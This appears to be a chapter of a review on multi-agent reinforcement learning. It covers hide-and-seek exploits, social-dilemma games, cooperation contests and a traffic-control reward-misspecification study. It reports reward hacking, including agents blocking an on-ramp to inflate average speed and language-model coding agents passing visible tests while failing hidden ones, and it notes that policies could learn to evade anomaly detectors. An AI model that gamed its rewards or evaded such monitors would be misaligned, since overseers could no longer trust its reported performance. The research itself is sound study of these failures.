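The penalty is 0.5 at x = 0.95, 1 at x = 1 and 2.7 at x = 1.5, and it stays at 10 from about x = 2.15 outwards. Because it rises gradually, an agent near the edge can learn which way is back. In hide-and-seek the penalty is flat, so the agent gets no warning before it crosses the line. But an agent standing at x = 1 loses only 1 per step, so it gains overall if being there avoids more than one collision every ten steps. Because the penalty stops rising at about 2.15, an agent already beyond that point has no immediate incentive to turn round.

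Boundary penalties can also slow learning. Baker and colleagues tried a variant in which seekers collect food and hiders guard it, with a penalty of 1 for hiders that go too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and boxed them in. This strategy emerged after about 70 billion training samples, compared with 35 billion without the penalty and 140 billion with the penalty in force for the whole episode.

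### Measuring progress when rewards are opposed

Apart from the boundary penalty, one team's reward is the negative of the other's. If the hiders are out of sight 60 percent of the time after the preparation phase, they average 0.2 per step and the seekers average −0.2. These averages stay the same whether both teams improve equally or neither improves. A rise in the hiders' reward could come from better hiding or worse seeking.

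A team's reward can fall even after it learns something useful. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes so that seekers couldn't surf on them. Baker and colleagues think teams of one or two hiders often lacked the time to lock them all.

Ratings such as TrueSkill can show whether agents beat their earlier versions, but not whether they do so with a new strategy or a refined old one. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. These figures matched the strategies fairly well, but someone had to know what to look for, and the total distance a box moves does not show where it went.

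They therefore proposed transfer tests. They reset the trained network's final layer and trained the network on five new single-agent tasks with the same kinds of objects. For object counting, they froze the agent's network and trained only a new output. They compared the results with those of an untrained network and of one trained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen.

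| Test | What the agent must do | Result after hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it must discover | Slightly better than both |
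| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as an untrained network, but slightly slower to learn |

Agents that had built shelters over millions of games had no advantage at building one around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game for a little retraining to separate them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and most of the comparisons rest on three training runs each.

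They also ran the tests on agents from each of the six stages. On lock and return, agents from the last stage did 20 percent better than those from the first. On the two building tasks, agents from all stages did about equally well, including those that had not yet learned to use any tools. Agents counted objects best at the first stage and later lost that ability. Progress through the strategies was therefore a poor guide to general skill with objects.

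The tests need their own rewards, which agents can also hack. In the lock-and-return test, locking the box earns a reward of 5 and unlocking it brings a penalty of 5, so an agent gains nothing by repeatedly doing both.

### Bug or invention?

Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of the six strategies that show what competition can produce, and OpenAI presented some of the six as strategies "we did not know our environment supported". In their closing discussion, however, Baker and colleagues list box surfing among the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment, and call for ways to build environments without such unwanted behaviour. Dharna and colleagues treat it as a simulator bug, and say the designers wanted strategies that a human might try and that did not rely on flaws in the physics.

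The seekers' strategy can reasonably be called inventive. The rules did not forbid it, and the seekers had no way to distinguish the quirk it used from the rest of the simulator's physics. They had to combine a box, a ramp that the hiders had locked and an odd property of the "move" action, and their success gave the hiders a new problem. In the food game, the hiders did something just as unexpected when they trapped the seekers. This relied on an ordinary rule, that seekers cannot move during the preparation phase, and Baker and colleagues reported it as a striking success.

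Surfing is among the best evidence that competition drives learners to search the possibilities of their world thoroughly. But it counts against Baker and colleagues' other claim, that the skills are physically grounded and relevant to humans, because a robot could use a ramp to get over a wall but could not surf a box. Surfing and the defence against it exist only because of the simulator's flaw, so only four of the six strategies should count as evidence for that claim.

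Penalizing surfing would have been the wrong fix under either reading. The seekers earned their reward by finding the hiders, as intended, so anyone who wanted to rule out surfing should have corrected the physics. SMAC's developers likewise changed the environment rather than the reward when agents handed their units over to StarCraft's built-in AI.

### The game with a pretrained agent

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) revisited hide-and-seek using GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that already had a great deal of knowledge about objects and tools. The game keeps the movable objects and ramps but differs in almost every other way.

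| | Baker and colleagues | Chi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players | One to three on each side, acting at the same time | One hider, then one seeker |
| Starting point | Random network | Pretrained model |
| Observations | Positions, speeds and sizes of visible objects | First-person images |
| Actions | Forces, grabbing and locking at every step | Short Python programs |
| What changes with practice | The network's weights | Written notes |
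| First shelters | About 25 million episodes | By round 4 |
| First use of ramps | About 100 million episodes | By round 10 |

After each round of five games, the hider and the seeker each review their own programs and the images they were allowed to see, then add lessons to a "playbook" for the next round. With these lessons, the players built shelters within 20 games and used ramps within 50. In one game a seeker's jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

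The abstract presents this as a large gain in learning efficiency, but Chi and colleagues later warn that the figures do not give a direct ratio. The warning is sound, because the 2019 agents had to discover what a ramp was for, while GPT-6 Astra only had to work out from pictures how to use one. Although the playbooks started empty, the model already knew what ramps were for and had probably read about the 2019 experiment, which was widely reported.

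The new version is also a weaker test of the arms race. The hider finishes before the seeker starts, so the two never react to each other within a game. Chi and colleagues give milestones only for shelters and ramps, the strategies a reader of the earlier work would think of first. Box surfing would be a more interesting test because it seems impossible from general knowledge of the physical world, so an agent would have to notice that the simulator behaves differently.

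## Shared-resource games: individual rewards, patience and collective failure

A group of learning agents can do badly even when every agent's reward is what the designer intended and the simulator works correctly. This can happen in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. For example, each boat in a fishing fleet profits from a larger catch, but if all of them fish as hard as they can, the stock collapses and every boat earns less. Researchers study social dilemmas in small games, most of them about collecting apples, and have tried several ways of getting selfish learners to cooperate.

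### The threshold for cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets R if both cooperate, P if both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector, with T > R > P > S. The values used earlier were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

If the game has no known last round, the players can punish each other. Suppose one player follows a rule of permanent retaliation, known as grim trigger: it cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A partner that always cooperates earns

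R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ).

A partner that defects now earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + γP/(1 − γ).

Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives R ≥ (1 − γ)T + γP, and therefore

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| γ | Always cooperate | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
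| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

When γ is above the threshold, two players who both retaliate have no reason to defect. But this doesn't make cooperation likely, because constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium at every value of γ. A player that cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1.

Learning agents tend to end up defecting because their partners don't retaliate at the start of training. Against an untrained partner, which acts at random, cooperation earns an average of 1.5 a round and defection earns 3. Each agent therefore learns to defect before the other has learned to punish.

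In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained two selfish learners on a repeated game with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2, so the threshold for γ is again 0.5. Each episode had a 10 percent chance of ending after every round, which has the same effect as γ = 0.9. The learners therefore had ample reason to keep cooperating if they ever reached cooperation, but they settled on constant defection. Baker notes from earlier work that a learner trained against a fixed tit-for-tat player does learn to cooperate. The two selfish learners lacked a partner that punished defection, and making them more patient would not have changed that.

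A population that already contains some retaliators may do better. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that selfish learners reached stable, nearly optimal cooperation when some learned faster than others. The different learning rates preserved the population's initial variety of strategies long enough for reciprocating to become worthwhile, but they could not create reciprocity in a population that started without it.

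### Gathering and Wolfpack

In most real dilemmas, cooperating takes a long sequence of actions that an agent has to learn, rather than the single action it takes in the prisoner's dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), using two games, each played by two independent learners for 1,000 steps.

In Gathering, a player earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set time. Players can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other player from the game for a while, which brings no reward in itself but leaves all the apples to the shooter. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often players fired. Players became more aggressive when apples grew back slowly and when removal lasted longer.

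In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the distance was longer.

To check that these games were social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues trained players under conditions that made them peaceful or aggressive, matched them against each other and used their average returns as the four payoffs R, P, S and T. In Gathering, most of the dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack also produced milder kinds, including some in which a wolf did best when both wolves cooperated but risked a low return if its partner did not.

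Leibo and colleagues then varied the discount factor, γ. In both games, agents with a higher γ defected more, the opposite of what the threshold would lead us to expect. In Gathering, this is probably because a player who shoots gives up apples now to collect more later. Suppose each player collects one apple every two steps while they share the map. One of them spends ten steps hunting the other instead of collecting, and then has the map to itself for 25 steps, collecting an apple at every step.

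| γ | Apples given up (discounted) | Apples gained (discounted) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

An impatient agent does better by collecting apples peacefully, while a patient agent does better by attacking its rival. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents stayed peaceful, because a player could not pick every apple and so gained nothing from removing its rival.

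Leibo and colleagues do not explain the effect in Wolfpack. The effect is surprising because a wolf that finds the prey first has to wait for its partner, and a patient wolf should be more willing to wait.

These results do not contradict the threshold, because the threshold assumes that players remember a defection and punish it. The agents in Gathering chose each action from the current image alone, so they could not remember an earlier defection. A higher γ increased the value of defecting without adding any long-term punishment for it.

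Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. In Gathering, aiming the beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so the larger network helped with the harder skill in each game. A researcher who compared two algorithms on Gathering alone could conclude that one was more cooperative when its agents had only failed to learn to aim.

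### Patience in language models and mixed groups

Language models behave more as the threshold would suggest. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes selfish language-model agents playing a donation game, in which a donor can give something up to help another player. The agents also gossip about how donors behaved. The paper tested γ at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, with only five runs per setting. Most models cooperated more at higher values, especially those built for step-by-step reasoning. The models treated γ as a fact about the game and mentioned it in their written reasoning, whereas in Gathering it determined which habits training strengthened. Gossip also gave the agents a memory of past behaviour and a way to punish it, both of which Gathering's agents lacked.

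Agents in the same game can also differ in patience. Suppose two players can divide 4 points a round. One has γ = 0.5 and the other γ = 0.9. An equal split is worth 4 to the impatient player and 20 to the patient one. If the impatient player takes all 4 points in the first round and the patient player takes everything afterwards, the impatient player's total is still worth 4, while the patient player's rises to 36. But after the first round, the impatient player has no reason to stick to this plan.

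Economists have worked out when such arrangements can hold. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) cites a 1999 result by Lehrer and Pauzner that players with unequal patience can sustain cooperation that equally patient players could not. Later work shows that when every player's discount factor is close enough to 1, any achievable division that gives each player more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium, including many that are poor for the group. The 2026 paper studies agents that pursue a combined objective, so it does not have to explain why the impatient player would keep to the arrangement.

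Some researchers give agents different discount factors during training to encourage cooperation. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes this as a choice of algorithm rather than a feature of the environment. This classification is reasonable if the benchmark counts apples without discounting, but if the discount factor represents how much an agent's owner cares about the future, changing it changes the task.

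### Harvest and Clean Up

The two most widely used shared-resource games have more players. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, now known as Harvest. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, and apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. In a later version, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability of 0.05 per step if at least three apples lie within two squares, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and 0 if there are none. The average wait is therefore 20, 50 or 200 steps, and a patch that loses its last apple stays bare until the episode ends.

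Suppose leaving an apple on the tree leads to two more apples later, after discounting. An agent alone in the orchard should leave it, since 2 is more than 1. If five agents are equally likely to pick the new apples, an agent that leaves the apple can expect only 0.4 of an apple in return, so it should take the apple now. The group then gets one apple instead of two.

In Perolat and colleagues' experiments, a single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. A group of selfish learners on a larger map did well at first, while still moving more or less at random. After about 900 episodes, they had become good at finding apples and stripped the orchard early in each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had before learning anything.

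The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500 because the agents learned to remove each other from the game. Each removal, made with a beam, lasted 25 steps, and the agents learned to use the beam as apples became scarce. With fewer agents picking at any one time, the apples had time to regrow, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues switched off the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had a beam. That agent drove the others out of part of the map, harvested that part carefully and collected more than they did.

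In Clean Up, agents must provide a shared resource rather than preserve one. Apples grow in a field fed by a river that gradually fills with waste. Apple growth slows as waste builds up and stops beyond a certain level. Each episode starts just past that level, so no apples grow until agents clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent does better by picking apples while others clean.

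One agent's return says little about how a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues reported four group measures.

| Measure | Definition | A way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward of all agents per step | One agent may have taken everything |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns | Agents that all earn very little score 1 |
| Sustainability | Average time step at which agents earn rewards | Agents that idle and then strip the orchard at the end score highly |
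| Peace | Average number of agents not removed by a beam | It can fall while the harvest improves |

With N agents and returns G₁ to G_N, equality is

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Gᵢ).

For two agents with returns of 30 and 10, the double sum is 40 and the denominator is 160, so E = 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. If one agent receives all the reward, E is 1/N, or 0.5 for two agents and 0.2 for five.

These measures are also proxies, and they are most useful together. When the agents in Perolat and colleagues' study discovered the beam, efficiency and sustainability rose while peace declined. Equality also fell on maps where agents could keep others out.

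### Guilt and envy

One response to a social dilemma is to change what the agents care about. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed to explain why people often share. If rᵢ is agent i's own payoff, its adjusted payoff among N agents is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

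where the sums run over the other agents j. The α term lowers the payoff when others earn more, which is a crude model of envy. The β term lowers it when the agent itself earns more, a crude model of guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects against a cooperator now receives 5 − 5β. Cooperating gives 3, so guilt removes the gain from defecting once β reaches 0.4. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because an agent that cooperates alone receives −5α, less than the 1 it would get by defecting. The agents must therefore still coordinate to reach mutual cooperation.

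Agents in Harvest pick apples at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues therefore replaced r in the two penalty terms with a running total that fades over time,

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. They trained groups of five. Each agent also had a beam for fining others, which cost the user 1 point and the target 50.

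Ordinary selfish learners failed in both games. In Clean Up, guilt worked well, with two of the five agents regularly cleaning the river and the group earning a large total reward. Envy did not help, because fining an idle agent does not teach it to clean. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but envy worked even when just one agent in five had it, because that agent fined those that took too many apples and so kept the orchard from being depleted.

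Each fine took 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples, so total reward rose much less than the number of apples collected. Hughes and colleagues call this solution "grossly inefficient".

In a test of why the guilt and envy penalties worked, delivering them late removed the benefit. Without the penalties, an agent that overharvests loses reward only much later, when apples run short, and it has trouble linking the loss to the overharvesting. The penalties arrive at about the time the agent overharvests. They resemble the shaped rewards in football, which also shorten the delay between an action and its consequence, but they are not guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged.

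### Random reward sharing

Baker's approach was to change the rewards only during training. In each training episode, agent i receives a weighted mixture of everyone's rewards,

rᵢ′ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ,

where the weights in each row of the table W add up to 1. Baker drew new weights for every episode and split the agents at random into groups that shared rewards only among themselves. OpenAI Five's team spirit gave every hero the same sharing rule, but here one agent might care a great deal about another that cared nothing for it.

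Each agent saw only its own noisy copy of W, with a random amount of noise, so it had to judge from its partner's behaviour whether the partner was friendly. In the tests, Baker turned off reward sharing, and each agent knew that it would receive only its own reward.

With payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2, suppose an agent gives weight w to its partner's reward and 1 − w to its own. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 4(1 − w) − 2w = 4 − 6w, and cooperating is worth 2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −2(1 − w) + 4w = 6w − 2, and defecting is worth 0. In both cases, cooperating is better exactly when w is above one third. Training therefore pairs an agent with some partners that have good reason to cooperate and others that do not, a variety that is missing when selfish learners train together.

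The trained agents cooperated with each other in the original game. They had also learned to reciprocate, defecting more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. When both agents received identical blurred copies, they never learned to reciprocate and ended up defecting. Filling 10 percent of the places in training with older versions of the agents also helped, because it gave the learners more kinds of behaviour to respond to.

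In Harvest and Clean Up, randomly sharing rewards among agents raised the group's total reward to the level of earlier methods, and making agents uncertain about the sharing made no difference. Baker says the method is not a "silver bullet" and tested it only with small groups.

Oasis, a survival game from the same study, has enough food for two of its three agents. Agents trained with random sharing died less often and earned more on average than selfish ones. In some runs, one agent suffered up to 90 percent of the deaths in an episode because the other two had formed an alliance and kept it away from the food. Measured by average reward, this is successful cooperation, but that measure doesn't reflect how unevenly the agents fared.

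### A solution or an easier game?

Adding a large enough guilt penalty to agents' rewards removes the temptation to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and leaves a coordination problem, which is easier to solve. Hughes and colleagues counted the extra apples in the original game, so the gain is real. Their result shows that agents with suitable preferences can manage a shared orchard well, but it leaves open how selfish agents might do so.

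Whether this matters depends on who controls the rewards. A company whose robots share a charging station can give them any reward it likes, including one based on their combined total, though this brings back the lazy-agent problem. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, describes a study in which uniformly altruistic agents earned fairly high rewards but appeared to become lazy and highly specialised. Hughes and colleagues also reject a shared reward because it assumes away the question of how individuals come to cooperate.

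If the agents belong to different owners, nobody can build guilt into all of them, and an owner who leaves it out may benefit. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable" and that cooperation required guilt in the whole group.

Baker's agents pass a harder test, because they play the original game with their original rewards and respond to defectors. This is better evidence of a solution to the dilemma itself, although the defectors were simple fixed programs. A stricter test would freeze the trained agents and train a new selfish agent against them. If the new agent learned to cooperate, that would at least suggest that exploiting the others is hard to learn. If it learned to get more reward by defecting, the agents' cooperation would not be an equilibrium.

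*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) builds reciprocity into the agents' strategy, so they don't have to discover retaliation by chance. The agents begin by cooperating, respond when a partner exploits them and later try to return to cooperation. This resembles tit-for-tat, extended to games in which cooperating takes many steps.

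### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

An agent trained only with cooperators may be weak against defectors, and its training score would not reveal this. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) therefore tests agents with partners they did not meet in training. Melting Pot began with 21 games, including versions of Harvest and Clean Up, and more than 80 test scenarios. Researchers on fully cooperative games use a related test called cross-play.

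Entrants may train in a game as much as they like, but they do not meet the test partners, which Melting Pot's designers trained separately. Some of these partners follow simple habits, such as cleaning the river only if others are cleaning. The number of tested agents varies:

- In resident mode, they outnumber the unfamiliar partners.
- In visitor mode, the unfamiliar partners outnumber them.
- In universalization mode, copies of one tested agent fill every place, to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

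The main score is the average return of the m tested agents, (1/m) Σ Gᵢ. Their partners' returns do not count.

If the score leaves out the partners' rewards, an agent can raise its score by exploiting them. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a visitor whose partners always cooperate gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

| Visitor | Visitor's score per round | Partner's reward | Total |
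|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Defects | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The defector scores higher but reduces the total. Against partners that retaliate, its score would soon fall to 1 a round, and it would also score 1 in universalization mode. The ranking of cooperators and defectors in such a benchmark therefore depends on how many partners retaliate and on the mix of modes.

Leibo and colleagues compared selfish learners with "prosocial" agents trained on the group's average reward. The prosocial agents scored lower overall. In some games they matched the selfish agents during training, but defectors exploited them in the tests. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents acting at random. Neither approach was enough across the whole set of games.

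The same study proposed secondary measures, including the unfamiliar partners' average return and how equal their returns were. On average, the partners earned more alongside prosocial agents, but the main score did not count this benefit.

### What the contest rewarded

In 2023, the NeurIPS conference hosted a public contest based on Melting Pot. In its announcement, NeurIPS promised a score based on "metrics representative of cooperative intelligence" and said the organisers wanted to learn what kinds of entries their definition would produce. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round tested their entries on 51 unseen scenarios. The score was again the tested agents' average return, scaled against earlier results.

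*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) says, citing the organisers' report, that the winner used a hand-written policy for each game. This did not break the rules, since entrants had full access to the games and only the partners were secret. A team could therefore win through detailed knowledge of the maps instead of an algorithm that learned to cooperate.

Tešić and colleagues then analysed the scores of all the entries. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For each entry, Tešić and colleagues estimated the probability θⱼ that it had skill j, for each of seven skills, and a "base chance" ρ of succeeding where a skill was not needed. Their model calculates an entry's expected score in a scenario by multiplying seven factors, one for each skill: θⱼ if the scenario requires skill j,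 and ρ if it does not.

The highest-scoring entries had much higher base chances. They had some skills more often than weaker entries, but several lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

The base chance alone is weak evidence for this. With ρ = 0.95, a scenario that requires no skills has an expected score of 0.95⁷ = 0.70. If it requires one skill and θ for that skill is 0.5, the expected score is 0.95⁶ × 0.5 = 0.37, and six of the seven factors are still ρ. Any entry that does well almost everywhere will therefore have a high ρ. The skill estimates are more informative, because a truly cooperative winner should also have led on those. But some skills were required in only a few scenarios, and Tešić and colleagues warn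 that the estimates for those skills are uncertain. They also dropped the labels that went with higher scores and did not account for differences between the games. The analysis supports the modest claim that a high score did not require strong cooperative skills.

In *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the organisers compare the returns of the tested agents and their partners for the top 12 teams, and similarly argue that the comparison supports using other measures alongside the average return.

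### Concordia: cooperation in words

The next contest, in 2024, used language-model agents in Concordia, a program in which language models run text-based worlds similar to tabletop role-playing games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* defines an agent as cooperatively intelligent if it can reach its own goals while making the group better off, across many settings and kinds of partner. Under this definition, a visitor that scores 5 by leaving its partner with 0 should do badly.

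*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes how the organisers tried to test for this. During a development phase, teams could submit agents to public tests and see the results. The final evaluation then placed the agents in unfamiliar situations they had no chance to train for. The organisers call this a "veil of ignorance". An agent has to work out through interaction what cooperation means in its current situation, and then cooperate.

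Keeping the situations secret makes it much harder to win with a hand-written policy like the one that won the Melting Pot contest, because entrants cannot write a separate plan for a world they have not seen. The organizers must still decide whose gains should count. An agent can understand strangers very well and use that skill to exploit them, so a score based only on the tested agents' returns would have the same weakness in Concordia as in Melting Pot.

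## Traffic control: average speed as a substitute for travel time

A road is also a shared resource, and a few automated cars can ease congestion for everyone by how they drive. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied whether stronger learners exploit a flawed reward more than weaker ones. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards across four simulators: traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

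### The roads and the rewards

The traffic simulator has two road layouts. In the merge task, cars from an on-ramp join a highway. In the bottleneck task, one to four controlled cars and 10 to 20 others drive through a stretch where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which each car goes as fast as possible but slows down when it gets too close to the car in front. They react to the controlled cars but do not learn.

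A single policy sets the acceleration of every controlled car, based on the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind each one. The case is multi-agent in the sense that many drivers share the road and affect each other. But there is only one learner, so conflicting rewards or changing partners cannot explain what goes wrong.

Pan and colleagues describe the traffic rewards in words. To put them into symbols, let T be the average travel time, A the average size of the accelerations, L the number of lane changes, V the average speed of all cars and Vₘ the average speed near the merge. With positive weights a and b, the true reward is roughly

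R = −T − aA − bL.

The stated objective includes only travel time and acceleration, but one proxy penalises lane changes too little, which implies that the true reward also penalises them. The formulas below assume that each proxy changes only one term.

| Proxy | Formula | Did true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | −T − a′A − bL, with a′ < a | No |
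| Penalises lane changes too little | −T − aA − b′L, with b′ < b | Yes, suddenly |
| Replaces travel time with speed | V − aA − bL | Yes, suddenly |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Vₘ − aA − bL | Yes, suddenly |

### Blocking the ramp

With average speed as the proxy, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the controlled car on the ramp. The highway cars then had no merging traffic to slow down for, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, the average speed rose. The people in the stopped car, and in any car behind it, never reached their destinations.

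Suppose eight cars on the highway and two on the ramp each have 600 metres to travel. If the ramp cars merge, all ten drive at 20 metres per second. If they stay on the ramp, the highway cars can drive at 30.

| | Merging | Blocking for 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the eight highway cars | 20 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the two ramp cars | 20 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed | 20 m/s | 24 m/s |
| Travel time of each highway car | 30 s | 20 s |
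| Travel time of each ramp car | 30 s | More than 300 s |
| Average travel time | 30 s | More than 76 s |

The two measures give different results because a stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share of that average, while its travel time can grow without limit. If the ramp cars waited briefly and still finished within 70 seconds, the average travel time would be below 30 seconds, and holding them back would improve both measures.

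Blocking also stops raising the proxy if the queue gets long enough. With eight cars moving at 30 metres per second and four standing still, the average speed falls back to 20 metres per second. Until then, blocking raises the proxy at every step while highway traffic keeps coming, so a higher discount factor would not remove the incentive.

In a simulator, the simplest fix is to penalize travel time directly, by subtracting 1 from the reward at every step for each car that has not finished its journey, including cars waiting on the ramp. Without discounting, these penalties add up to the total travel time in steps. A real city may not be able to time every journey, which makes a proxy such as average speed tempting.

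### Do stronger learners do more harm?

Pan and colleagues varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. They also tested three other kinds of capability, each in a single simulator.

| Change | Simulator | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | All four | Usually rose | Fell for five of the nine proxies |
| Finer control of acceleration | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
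| Longer training | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| More testing for the virus | COVID-19 | No clear change | Fell slightly |

The test of finer control rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed number, then made that number smaller. In the COVID-19 simulator, more testing gave the policy more accurate data on infections, and the proxy reward left out the political cost of restrictions.

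Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they also passed more checkpoints and scored more points.

*SpecBench* (2026) found that language-model coding agents did almost equally well on the tests they could see, but stronger models did better on hidden tests. The stronger models therefore had a smaller reward-hacking gap, though it was never zero. By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking appeared in language models only above a certain size in the environment it studied.

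These results fit the traffic experiment. A weak programmer can write brittle code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones simply for lack of skill, so greater capability helps. On the highway, even small networks could merge, and larger ones used their extra capability to find a policy that scored better on the proxy. Whether stronger agents hack more therefore depends on which is harder to learn, doing the task properly or exploiting the reward.

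### How strong is the evidence for phase transitions?

Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for a capability threshold at which an agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and its true reward drops sharply. They argue that these shifts come with little warning, so extrapolating from smaller models would not predict them.

The researchers found phase transitions for four of the nine proxies, three in traffic and one in the COVID-19 simulator, so the evidence comes from only two simulators. They also trained a modest number of policies. For a later test with average speed as the proxy, they collected 23 merge policies that one of them could clearly label acceptable or problematic, and only seven were problematic. They estimated each policy's true reward from five simulated runs.

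The sudden drop is partly due to the road layout. A car either joins the highway or stays on the ramp, so a small change in the policy network can cause a large change in travel time. The warning is still valid, since many real tasks involve similar choices. But the experiment gives little reason to expect a threshold in every task, or at the same network size if the policies were retrained.

### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

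An observer might notice that a policy behaves strangely even when nobody can measure the true reward. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, Polynomaly, on this idea. A detector is given a trusted policy, which humans have checked and found acceptable, and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic.

The detectors run the unknown policy and regularly compare its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would have in the same situation. They measure the difference with either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The policy's score is either the average difference over the run or the largest difference minus the smallest. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing would give 50.

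| Task | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merge, speed near the merge only | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merge, average speed | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

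No detector worked well on every task, and the two averages were barely better than chance at identifying the policies that exploited average speed. The samples are also small. With seven problematic policies, how a detector classifies one of them can change its result by up to 14 percentage points.

Such a detector measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one rather than how much harm it does, so it could also flag a policy that drives much better. Pan and colleagues suggest using detectors during training to discourage bad behaviour, but warn that the policy would then learn to evade them.

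### Correlated proxies

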